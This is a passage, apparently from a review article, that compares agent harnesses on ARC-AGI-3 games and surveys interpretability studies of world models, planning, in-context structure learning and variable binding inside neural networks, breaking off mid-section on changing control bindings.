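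Wu and colleagues at Amazon Web Services tracked whether agents reused their scripts in seven runs of PRO-LONG's loop with Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 5 and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. Of the 2,319 scripts that agents wrote on a level they went on to complete, 74% had no further use, meaning that no later script called them, copied from them or replaced them with a new version. Scripts called other scripts 630 times, but only 33 of those calls were to a script from an earlier level.

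Most scripts contained details of one level, so they were not reused on later ones. A simulator for level 5 of SP80, for instance, set the board size to 19 by 19 when it loaded, which made it useless on level 6, where the board was a different size. Code for the general rules lasted longer. When the agent rewrote its simulator for level 6 of SU15, it kept unchanged the five functions that encoded the rules of the game and replaced the four that described the player's disc, the pieces on the board, the pursuers and the winning condition.

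This makes ARC Prize's description of Astra building a growing library for TU93 seem unusual, although Wu and colleagues did not study Astra. It also makes it harder to judge what an agent knows from its final program. An agent may abandon a script that contains a rule and then include the rule in its next script, having either remembered it or derived it again from the log.

Writing many scripts did not guarantee a high score. One Qwen run wrote 1,274 scripts and scored 8.39% on the public games, while the best Opus 5 run wrote 734 and scored 99.95%. Wu and colleagues had removed the hints about how games work from the prompt for that Opus 5 run.

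### High scores without a required program

*VISTA* (Han, Hu et al., 2026), which presents a harness from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the strongest case against the need for a program. The harness gives the agent a picture of the board and two files for notes, one for lasting knowledge of the game and one for the current situation. It also stores every frame, including those in the middle of an animation. The agent can retrieve any frame, enlarge part of it or read the exact colours of selected pixels. Before acting, the agent predicts the result in ordinary language.

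On the 25 public games, VISTA scored 100.00% with Claude Opus 5 and 99.00% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 used 7,302 actions. (Han and colleagues, like Rodionov, cannot rule out that the games were in the models' training data.)

Han and colleagues also built the harness up in stages with Sol, starting from ARC Prize's official setup:

| Added at each stage | Score |
|---|---|
| Official setup with text grids | 13.33% |
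| Pictures instead of text | 47.32% |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66% |
| Continuous conversation with compaction | 65.82% |
| Two note files and advice to build a model of the game | 70.05% |
| Stored frames that the agent can inspect | 94.10% |
| Exact pixel colours | 99.00% |

Notes added about four points, and access to old frames added 24. Pictures made the largest difference at the beginning, but the complete harness did about equally well with text grids. Pictures may have helped early on because they take about 308 tokens each, compared with about 4,000 for a text grid, and so leave more room for the history of the game. That room would matter less once the agent can look up any earlier frame. Like PRO-LONG's log, VISTA's frame store keeps the full record and lets the agent search it.

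NVIDIA adapted VISTA's approach to its own coding agent, AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), which it first used to speed up code for graphics processors. AVO received text grids instead of pictures. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that can redirect it when it stops making progress. With Opus 5, it scored 100.00% on the public games in 6,624 actions.

NVIDIA puts this at about 12% fewer actions than VISTA, based on a count of 7,542 for VISTA. The difference is about 9% using the 7,302 that Han and colleagues report. NVIDIA's headline comparison is more misleading because it describes Opus 5 as rising from a 30% baseline to 100%, but the 30% comes from the semi-private games. Han and colleagues calculated from ARC Prize's results for individual games that Opus 5 scored 40.68% on the public set with the official harness. NVIDIA does caution that its two figures do not measure AVO's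 contribution.

Tycho, whose agents did build simulators, is a closer comparison. Its perfect run with Opus 5 took only 17 more actions than AVO's. If simulators save actions by letting agents test moves in advance, AVO may have saved about as many another way. But AVO can write and run code, and NVIDIA doesn't say whether it did so during the games. VISTA is better evidence on whether agents need simulators, because its agent worked from stored pictures and notes without writing programs.

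The Duck, a harness from Tufa Labs, has a small model, Qwen 3.6 27B, play by running Python in an interactive session. It was the top open-source entry at the first milestone, on 30 June, of a competition on Kaggle, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026). Its developers found that their handmade tools hurt the model's performance and that it did better when it improvised. But they kept a few of the tools, including one that divides the board into regions.

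The runners-up at that milestone chose actions directly from images of the board, without writing programs. The third-placed entry could generate several candidate actions and pick among them, but its best run had this feature switched off. ARC Prize does not give the scores, so the size of the Duck's lead is unknown.

### Whether agents need explicit planners

The scores in this table come from agents that did not have to build a simulator or planner.

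| Agent | Model | Games | Attempts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.5 | 25 public, 500 actions each | average of five | 41.2% |
| PRO-LONG | GPT-5.5 | 25 public, 500 actions each | best of five | 60.1% |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Fable 5 | 25 public, 2,000 actions each | average per attempt | 94.6% |
| PRO-LONG | Claude Fable 5 | 25 public, 2,000 actions each | best of two, some games played once | 97.4% |
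| PRO-LONG loop (Wu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 25 public | three runs with different settings | 96.87–99.95% |
| VISTA | Claude Opus 5 | 25 public, 2,000 actions each | one result reported | 100.00% |
| VISTA | GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 public, 2,000 actions each | one result reported | 99.00% |
| AVO | Claude Opus 5 | 25 public | not stated | 100.00% |
| The Duck | Qwen 3.6 27B | hidden competition games | not stated | first place at the June milestone, no score given |

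A harness evidently doesn't have to require an explicit planner for an agent to do well on the public games. Rodionov's comparison of text and code in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* supports this. But most of these agents were free to write a planner, and some did, so their results count only against making planners compulsory. In M0R0, where the PRO-LONG agent wrote its own search, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without the log. Since the agent without the log could also write code, the difference shows the value of having a record to build the search on more than the value of searching.

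The choice of games also limits the conclusion. People completed all of them without a computer's help, so every level can be solved without an explicit planner. In a game that required an exact route of several hundred moves past many patrols, an agent without code might do much worse than one with code. Visually complicated games might instead favor agents without code. Han and colleagues expect programs to become harder to write as scenes become more complex. When they rendered the public games in 3D, VISTA still scored 84.12%, though it needed 20,640 actions. They did not run a program-building agent on the 3D versions, so their expectation remains untested.

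An agent that plays well without a program may still be planning. VISTA's agent wrote down predictions before it acted, and it may have compared several moves in its written reasoning or only in its activations. Its scores don't show whether it searched this way or had learned to recognize good moves without comparing them.

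## Evidence of environment models inside neural networks

Researchers would have to examine the activations of an agent like the one in VISTA to find out whether it plans internally. So far, they have examined activations mainly in small networks that learned a single game, because they can check their findings against the true state of the board at every move.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a network reads lists of key presses on the 10-by-10 board, and researchers want to know whether it keeps track of the figure's column. They would take these steps:

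1. Run the network on many games and save its activations after each key press at one layer (a stage of the network's computation), together with the figure's true column.
2. Train the probe to predict the column from the activations, without changing the network.
3. Test the probe on games it has not seen.
4. Repeat the procedure with a network whose weights are random.

The simplest kind is a linear probe,

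$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$$

where $x$ is the list of activations and $W$ the weights that the probe learns. Each possible column gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

The comparison with random weights is necessary because the key presses are in the input, and even a random network passes on some information about them. Also, if the activations contained only a copy of the key presses, a large enough probe could learn to add them up and report the right column, even though the network had never calculated it.

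A network may also contain information that it doesn't use. If its only task were to predict a counter that falls by one every turn, the figure's column might still be readable from its activations but wouldn't affect its predictions.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information by changing its activations. They make the probe read column 7 instead of column 4, let the network finish its computation, and check whether its predictions now fit column 7. They also need to show that a random change of the same size does not have the same effect. If the targeted change leaves the predictions the same, the network was not using the information, at least not in the form the probe found. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* calls a representation "inert" in a given context if a probe can read it but it plays no causal role in the response.

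### Othello-GPT

The best-known example concerns Othello, a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board. A player places a disc to trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from Othello games. The model had 60 move tokens, one for each square except the four central ones, which are filled at the start. It was given no board, no rules and no information about which squares were adjacent. One copy was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games.

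The top prediction of the copy trained on random games was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed from the training data every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. The network's error rate was still only 0.02%.

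They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest percentage error rate across layers. Always answering "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The nonlinear probe has one more layer than the linear probe, but it did hardly better on the random network, so the extra layer alone can't explain the 1.7% error rate.

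For the intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations until the probe read the opposite colour there. They did this by repeatedly applying

$$x' = x - \alpha \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the probe's reading is from the desired board and $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. Networks learn by the same method, except that training adjusts the weights and this procedure adjusts the activations. The researchers repeated the edit at several successive layers, because later layers would otherwise pick up information from before the change.

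Editing the network's representation of the board reduced the average number of errors in its top predictions from 2.68 to 0.12. An error was either a legal move on the edited board that the predictions missed or an illegal one that they included. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have seen such boards in training, so this is strong evidence that it used the represented board to find legal moves.

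### A simpler code for the board

Li and colleagues' linear probes had failed because they were trained to read whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg instead trained linear probes to read whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for the black-and-white ones.

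A little algebra explains the difference. Let $m$ be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $p$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

$$c = m \times p$$

A linear probe can only add up activations, so it can read $m$ if the network stores it but can't multiply $m$ by $p$. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 76% of the time, close to the linear probes' actual accuracy.

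The discovery also made the intervention simpler. Nanda and colleagues could change the owner of a disc on the represented board by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer. This left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as the earlier method left. They could also remove a disc, which left 0.02 errors.

The represented board explained only part of the network's behaviour. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler cues may be enough late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. But editing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, with only 0.112 errors, so the network seems to have combined several methods.

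In 2024, the researcher jylin04 and others found that Othello-GPT works out the board through computations that resemble a "bag of heuristics" instead of a coherent world model, according to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025). An invented example of such a heuristic is that if a player has just moved to B3, the opponent has C3 and the player has D3, then C3 changes hands. This heuristic covers one line of three squares, while the actual rule of Othello covers lines of any length anywhere on the board.

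This is consistent with the earlier interventions, which tested whether the network uses its representation of the board. A network can use that representation even if hundreds of local heuristics update it. But a network that updates it this way would lack the compact, general rule that makes a symbolic model useful in new situations.

### Good directions from a bad map

Othello-GPT's low rate of illegal moves is not strong evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. Suppose each column holds 1,000 discs and a program picks columns at random, with no information about the board. Every move it could pick is legal in more than 99% of possible positions, because columns are so rarely full.

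If a network predicted exactly the right set of legal moves in every position, it would allow exactly the legal games. The Connect Four example shows that a network can be almost right about the next move without being close to right about the game. Two different positions can permit the same next moves and many of the same longer sequences.

Suppose the third column has room for four more discs in one position and five in another, while the other columns are nearly empty. Both positions allow any short sequence that puts at most four discs in the third column, but only the second allows a fifth. To find out whether a network can tell the positions apart, a test has to include sequences that put five discs in that column.

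Vafa and colleagues therefore propose two tests. In the compression test, two different histories lead to the same state, and the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the histories lead to different states, and the network should recognise the sequences that separate them. If $B$ is the set of shortest sequences that are possible from the first state but not from the second, and $M$ is the set that the network allows after the first history but not after the second, then one measure of success is

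$$\text{recall} = \frac{|B \cap M|}{|B|}$$

The random Connect Four program allows every sequence after every history, so its recall is zero. In the game with the reversing tile, a network would fail the distinction test if it treated two identical pictures as the same state when the figure had touched the tile before only one of them.

The researchers applied these tests to networks trained on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Some networks learned from shortest routes, others from routes varied to imitate the effects of traffic, and others from random walks.

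The networks did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were possible, they usually found the shortest route, and their activations seemed to encode the taxi's location. Yet they did badly on the compression and distinction tests. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by each network's directions, they found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that do not exist. The networks also became much worse at finding routes when the researchers added detours.

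Language models assign some probability to almost every sequence, so the test scores depend on the probability threshold above which a sequence counts as allowed. Vafa and colleagues tried several thresholds to check for this effect. The failure on detours is easier to interpret because it doesn't require a threshold. A driver who has memorised good routes but has no accurate map may get lost when a street closes.

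### Orbits without Newton's law

The taxi study tested networks on the kind of sequence they had learned to produce. In their 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested what a network carries over to a new task. In their "inductive bias probe", they train the network further on a small amount of data for that task and examine how it generalises, without reading its activations. A network that has learned a world model should treat cases with the same underlying state alike and tell different states apart.

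Vafa and colleagues trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the positions of planets. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then made 100 small data sets in which the correct answer was a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. After further training on these, the network often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for very similar ones.

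They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force between a planet and its sun. According to Newton, the strength of this force is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. The network predicted forces poorly even in our own solar system. To find the law that its predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They repeated this with five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was

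$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which depends on neither the distance nor the second mass. When they trained a comparison model directly on the masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

The training data may explain some of this failure. If a planet is much lighter than its sun, its orbit hardly depends on its own mass, and the simulation left out the pull between planets. A network can therefore predict positions well without representing a planet's mass, but it needs the mass to calculate the force. The sun's slight wobble could in principle reveal the mass, but the network received positions in steps of about 0.014 times the distance from the Earth to the sun, and Jupiter moves our sun by only about 0.005 times that distance. The comparison model had the advantage of receiving the masses directly.

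The network could work out distance from the positions, so missing masses would not explain why three of the five formulas leave it out. But symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the network did not generalise according to Newton's law than that it had learned five other laws. The network's design also matters. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 study that recovered Newton's law of gravity from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

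### What carries over from Othello

Vafa and colleagues also applied their method to Othello. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained the network on a few labelled games, and examined its answers for other games. One score measures whether the network gives the same answer for different games that lead to the same board, and the other measures whether it gives different answers for different boards. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

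Learning to predict Othello moves did not make a transformer, the type of network behind Othello-GPT and most language models, more likely to generalise according to the board, and it made the network worse at telling boards apart. The trained network scored 0.703 on the first measure and 0.624 on the second, compared with 0.708 and 0.843 for the same type of network without that training.

Further tests suggested that this was because networks that had learned to predict moves tended to treat boards as alike if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right set of legal moves. The network had enough information to predict moves without representing the full board.

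This is compatible with Li and colleagues' successful edits, which show that Othello-GPT uses a represented board to predict moves. Vafa and colleagues measured what their networks learned from a few examples of another task. A network could contain a detailed board and still fail this test if further training picked up other features, such as the set of legal moves, more easily. The result still matters for agents in new games, which must apply what they have learned to levels where the task has changed.

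### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Representing a board is different from planning moves on it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that had learned by trial and error to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Its designers had not given it a simulator or a search algorithm.

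Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route that the probes could detect before the agent followed it. The agent developed the route over successive steps of computation, extending it from both boxes and targets and revising parts that would not work. By adding the probes' vectors to the activations, the researchers could make the agent adopt and carry out a different route.

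This is better evidence of internal planning than a high score, because the researchers found the plan before the agent acted and then changed its behaviour by changing the plan. But the agent had trained on a very large number of Sokoban levels, and its network was built to process a board square by square. A language model in an unfamiliar game must learn the rules within a single context.

### Words on a hidden grid

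Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied a much simpler case of learning within one context. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4 by 4 grid and took a random walk across it, writing down each word they passed. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with publicly available weights, was given only this list and had to predict a next word that was adjacent to the current one on the grid.

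After about a thousand words, the model gives adjacent words a total probability of about 90%. Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. With enough context, the 16 points formed a recognisable grid. To measure this more precisely, they calculated

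$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The value is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, which Park and colleagues took as evidence that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

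The model kept its knowledge of the normal order of the days of the week when they were arranged in a ring in the wrong order. The two strongest directions in its representations still showed the normal order, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Even so, with enough context, the model's predictions followed the new ring.

### Copying as an alternative explanation

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that the grid in the activations may be a by-product of induction circuits, which repeat earlier pairs. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. In a walk across a grid, every word is next to the one before it, so this rule always predicts a valid next word without a map.

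The circuit relies on two kinds of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. One kind passes information about each word to the position after it, and the other finds what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. Arditi disabled the heads that did each job most strongly and measured the effect on accuracy, which was about 0.90 with all heads working:

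| Disabled heads | Accuracy | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| 32 that find what followed earlier | about 0.40 | still visible |
| 32 that pass on the previous word | about 0.30 | disrupted |
| 32 others, chosen at random | about 0.85 | not reported |

In the first row, which is the most informative, the model's accuracy fell by more than half even though the grid remained visible, so the grid was not enough for good predictions.

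Arditi also explains where the grid could come from. If each word's activations absorb some information from the word before, then on average they absorb a mixture of all its neighbours. He gave each of the 16 words a random vector $e_i$ and added the average of its neighbours' vectors once:

$$\tilde{e}_i = e_i + \frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_j$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of word $i$. The random vectors had shown no pattern, but the mixed ones formed a clear grid. The reason is that neighbours now share ingredients. For two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, each with four neighbours, the similarity of the mixed vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) is about 0.4. For two diagonal ones it is about 0.1, and for words more than two steps apart it is close to zero.

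This explanation is incomplete. The attention heads that pass on the previous word work from the start of the text, but the grid only becomes clear much later. Real attention heads also transform the information they pass on, while the calculation only adds it.

In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues argue that the model both copies and infers structure. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same 16 words and found the two patterns in separate directions of the activations. When they added the average difference between grid and ring activations to the activations in new ring contexts, the predictions moved about 45% of the way towards those for the grid. Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

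Kowalyshyn and colleagues' other evidence is weaker. They copied activations from a grid context into a ring context and found that the model favoured grid neighbours it had not seen together in the ring context. The effect was large at layer 30 of 32, but by then the activations contain most of the finished prediction. The model had very probably seen those pairs in the grid context, so the activations could contain predictions it had made by repeating them. The researchers also report that the activations came to match the ring more closely as the context grew, but their measure rose from 0.785 to 0.828, and a higher value means a worse match.

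One experiment tested whether a neural network favors simple structures. Listing the connections takes 96 bits for a grid and 64 for a ring, and the model needed more context to follow the grid. This fits the principle of minimum description length, which favors structures with shorter descriptions. But grids and rings also differ in other ways, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of complexity.

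### Using the structure for something new

Copying is enough to continue a walk, but not to answer a new kind of question about the grid. Lepori and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* with four open-weight models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family and OLMo-2-13b. They first put the walk in the user's message instead of at the beginning of the model's reply, so that a few formatting tokens separated the last word from the prediction. The models' accuracy fell sharply, even though their activations represented the grid at least as well as before. This drop is what one would expect if the models had relied on copying, because the token before the prediction was no longer a word from the walk.

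The researchers then gave the models a walk followed by several pairs of words that all obeyed one rule, such as "move two squares down", and asked them to apply the rule to another word. A two-square move never occurs in the walk, so a model can't copy the answer and has to work out where the words are. On the 4 by 4 grid, the models reached about 40%, and most other results were poor. When the prompt listed every word with its coordinates, some exceeded 75% on the same grid. They could often apply the rule when given the layout, but had difficulty when they had to infer it.

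Lepori and colleagues also tested four reasoning models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5. Some did reasonably well when the words lay along a line, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models got almost every answer right when the prompt included the coordinates. Gemini 2.5 Pro did consistently worse without a reasoning trace, but Flash sometimes did better.

All four reasoning models date from 2025, before the large rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, so newer ones may do better. The task is also harder in one respect than a game on a screen, where the player can see the positions of objects and choose experiments. Even so, the effect of listing coordinates suggests one reason why written notes help an agent: a model may be able to use a fact in its prompt that it can't use when the fact is only implicit in its activations.

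### Reasoning models in unfamiliar games

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to probe the activations of a large reasoning model while it plays an unfamiliar game. The closest experiments either examine networks trained at length on one game or use simple tasks such as the hidden grid. Research on ARC-AGI-3 agents has concentrated on what the agents write. In Twin, for example, the agent writes several rival tests for the goal and discards a test if reaching the state it describes does not end the level. Skoutnev and colleagues can follow this process closely, but the world model they describe is a Python program outside the network.

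Outsiders could run such a study on a model with public weights, such as the small Qwen model in the Duck, but not on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, because they can't access those models' activations. In the game with the reversing tile, researchers could collect pairs of identical screens, one from before the figure touched the tile and one from after, and train a probe on the model's activations to identify which was which. They would have to remove any mention of the reversal from the notes, since the probe might otherwise just detect the text. If they then changed the activations so that the probe gave the opposite reading, a model that used this information should predict that the left key would move the figure the other way. It should also change its prediction for the up key, even if it had never pressed that key after touching the tile.

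## Evidence of symbol-like processing inside language models

Predicting what the up key does without having tried it means applying a general rule to a new case. Researchers have looked for mechanisms that do this inside language models, mostly with a much simpler task based on the pattern ABA, in which the third word repeats the first.

### What the pattern requires

Suppose a model reads the lines "lamp fern lamp" and "coin drum coin", and then the unfinished line "rope milk". The correct next word is "rope". A network that found it by processing symbols would need:

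- **Variables separate from their values.** "Lamp" and "coin" both fill the place A, so the network needs a representation of A that is the same for both. The word alone can't supply it, because in "fern lamp lamp" the same word fills the place B.
- **Binding.** In the last line, A stands for "rope" and B for "milk". The network has to record this link, which holds for that line only.
- **A rule for any value.** "End with A" has to work for "rope" and "milk" even if no text has ever put those two words together.

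A table of answers would be impractical, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 99,990,000 ordered pairs of different words. Repeating earlier pairs, as the induction circuits in the hidden-grid experiments do, is not enough either, because nothing has followed "milk" before.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) call the first of these properties invariance. They also look for indirection, where a variable works as a pointer to content stored elsewhere.

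### Attention heads

A transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and updates it layer by layer, using attention heads to move information between positions. At each position $i$, a head computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and some content $v_i$. (Specialists call the content a "value", which has nothing to do with the value of a variable.) The head compares the query with the keys of the current and earlier positions, and adds up their contents according to how well they match:

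$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

$d$ is the dimension of the queries and keys, and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1. If one key matches the query far better than the rest, the head in effect copies the content from that position.

### Three kinds of head

Yang and colleagues studied Llama-3.1 70B most closely. It has 80 layers with 64 heads each, or 5,120 heads, and it completed 95% of the patterns correctly after two examples. They propose that three kinds of head do the work in sequence:

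| Kind of head | Layers | What it matches | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | early | the third word of an example with the earlier copy of that word | the place of that copy in the line, which identifies the variable |
| Symbolic induction | middle | the end of the prompt with the third word of each example | the variable found there |
| Retrieval | late | the predicted variable with the word bound to it in the unfinished line | the word itself |

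In the example, the abstraction heads match the second "lamp" with the first and mark it as A, and they do the same for "coin". The induction heads find an A at the end of both examples and predict another A. The retrieval heads then turn that A into "rope".

The attention patterns largely agreed with this account. Yang and colleagues also compared the heads' outputs across prompts to see what the heads pass on. A head that represents variables should produce similar outputs whenever the variable is the same, and a head that represents words should do so whenever the word is the same. For abstraction heads, the observed similarities correlated at 0.56 with the pattern expected for variables and at 0.24 with the pattern expected for words. The corresponding correlations were 0.69 and 0.03 for induction heads, and 0.11 and 0.35 for retrieval heads, which should deliver a word.

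The variable A may simply mean "the first word of the line", since the abstraction heads seem to pass on a position in the line. A player in a game needs variables that are not tied to position, because an object keeps its identity when it moves. Researchers could test whether A is tied to position by putting extra words in front of some lines, so that A did not always come first.

### The causal tests

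Yang and colleagues tested the abstraction heads with pairs of prompts like these:

- "lamp fern lamp", "coin drum coin", "rope milk" (ABA)
- "fern lamp lamp", "drum coin coin", "milk rope" (ABB)

The correct answer to both prompts is "rope", and both complete examples end in the same words. Only the variable differs, since the final "lamp" is A in the ABA prompt and B in the ABB prompt. The researchers copied a head's activations at those final words from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt. If the activations carry the variable, the model should now complete "rope milk" with "milk", an answer that neither prompt would produce on its own.

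They measured how far the copying shifted the model from "rope" towards "milk", on a scale where a score of $s$ multiplies the odds of "milk" against "rope" by $e^s$. In Llama-3.1 70B, the strongest single abstraction heads scored about 0.5 and the strongest symbolic induction heads about 1. Retrieval heads, which the researchers tested by swapping words instead of variables, reached about 1.2. These effects are reliable but modest. A score of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 1.6, which would only reduce odds of 20 to 1 in favour of "rope" to about 12 to 1, so the computation must be spread over many heads.

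Disabling heads had a larger effect. When Yang and colleagues disabled the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result when they started with low-scoring heads in the same layers.

They then repeated the copying tests on 12 more models, for a total of 13 from the GPT-2, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families. All except the GPT-2 models were nearly perfect when given ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The GPT-2 models did poorly and had no reliable abstraction heads for the pattern ABB.

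Llama-3.1 70B also showed the three stages in analogies between letter strings and between words, but this evidence is weaker. In the word analogies, the strongest abstraction heads scored only about 0.06 for antonyms and 0.14 for synonyms. Different heads often mattered for different relations, which would be unexpected if a single general-purpose mechanism handled them all.

Wessel, in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, traced the same three stages in three model families as the number of examples grew. With no examples, the models were right 1% of the time, since nothing in the prompt revealed the rule. Copying in activations from prompts with examples raised accuracy to 56%. Wessel concludes that the circuit is already in the weights and that the examples only supply its input. If so, a model that picks up ABA is selecting a circuit it already has, while a new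 game may require it to put together a rule that no existing circuit handles.

### Which figure holds the key

The retrieval heads can return "rope" only if the model has bound it to A. In a game, a player has to remember that the red figure holds a key and the blue one holds a gem. Adding up vectors for "red", "key", "blue" and "gem" would not show which figure holds which object, because the total would be the same if the figures exchanged objects.

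Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that models solve this problem with binding IDs. A binding ID is a vector that works like a numbered tag, which the model adds to the representations of both an entity and its attribute:

$$z_{\text{red}} = f_{\text{red}} + b_1, \quad z_{\text{key}} = f_{\text{key}} + b_1, \quad z_{\text{blue}} = f_{\text{blue}} + b_2, \quad z_{\text{gem}} = f_{\text{gem}} + b_2$$

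The model retrieves what the red figure holds by locating the object with the tag $b_1$. When Feng and Steinhardt swapped the positions of two attributes' activations, the model still paired each attribute with its original entity, so the pairing did not depend on the attributes' order in the text.

The later paper *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) complicates this picture. It tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on ten binding tasks. Retrieving an item by its place in the order worked well near the beginning and end of a text but became unreliable in the middle. The models supplemented it with a lexical mechanism, which uses the word paired with the item, and a reflexive one, which points directly to the item. An agent that relied on order alone would often confuse the objects on a board with 20, because most of them are in the middle, a problem that doesn't arise with only two figures.

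McCoy, Soulos and colleagues tested a more general kind of binding, in which the network multiplies a thing by its role instead of adding a tag. Take invented vectors (2, 1) for the key, (0, 3) for the gem, (1, 0) for "held by red" and (0, 1) for "held by blue". Multiplying every number in an object's vector by every number in its role's vector gives a small grid, and the two grids add up to

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

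The first column shows what the red figure holds, and the second shows what the blue figure holds. If the figures exchange objects, the columns swap, so the result is different.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) fitted an equation of this kind to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. The paper then replaced the model's own representations of the input with the results of the equation and tested the model on six tasks, including arithmetic, syllogisms and predicting the output of short Python programs. Accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points.

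The researchers could also change one part of the structure at a time by subtracting one combination of thing and role and adding another. In the Python task, the model has to remember which list each variable name stands for. When they moved a letter from one list to the other in the activations, the model answered 95% of the time as if the program had been written that way. The average success rate across 31 kinds of edit was 90.3%.

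This is the best evidence so far that a reasoning model uses structured combinations of parts. But McCoy and colleagues had to supply the roles, such as "second letter of the list called x", and they used short inputs built from fixed templates. They also edited only the model's representation of the question and did not examine a long reasoning trace, where a model playing a game would do much of its reasoning.

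### Which way is "left" now

Bindings can change during a game. For example, one kind of tile might turn the controls a quarter turn clockwise, and another might swap left and right. After the figure touches one of each, the left key moves it up if it touched the turning tile first, and down if it touched the swapping tile first. So a player can't keep track of the bindings just by counting tiles.

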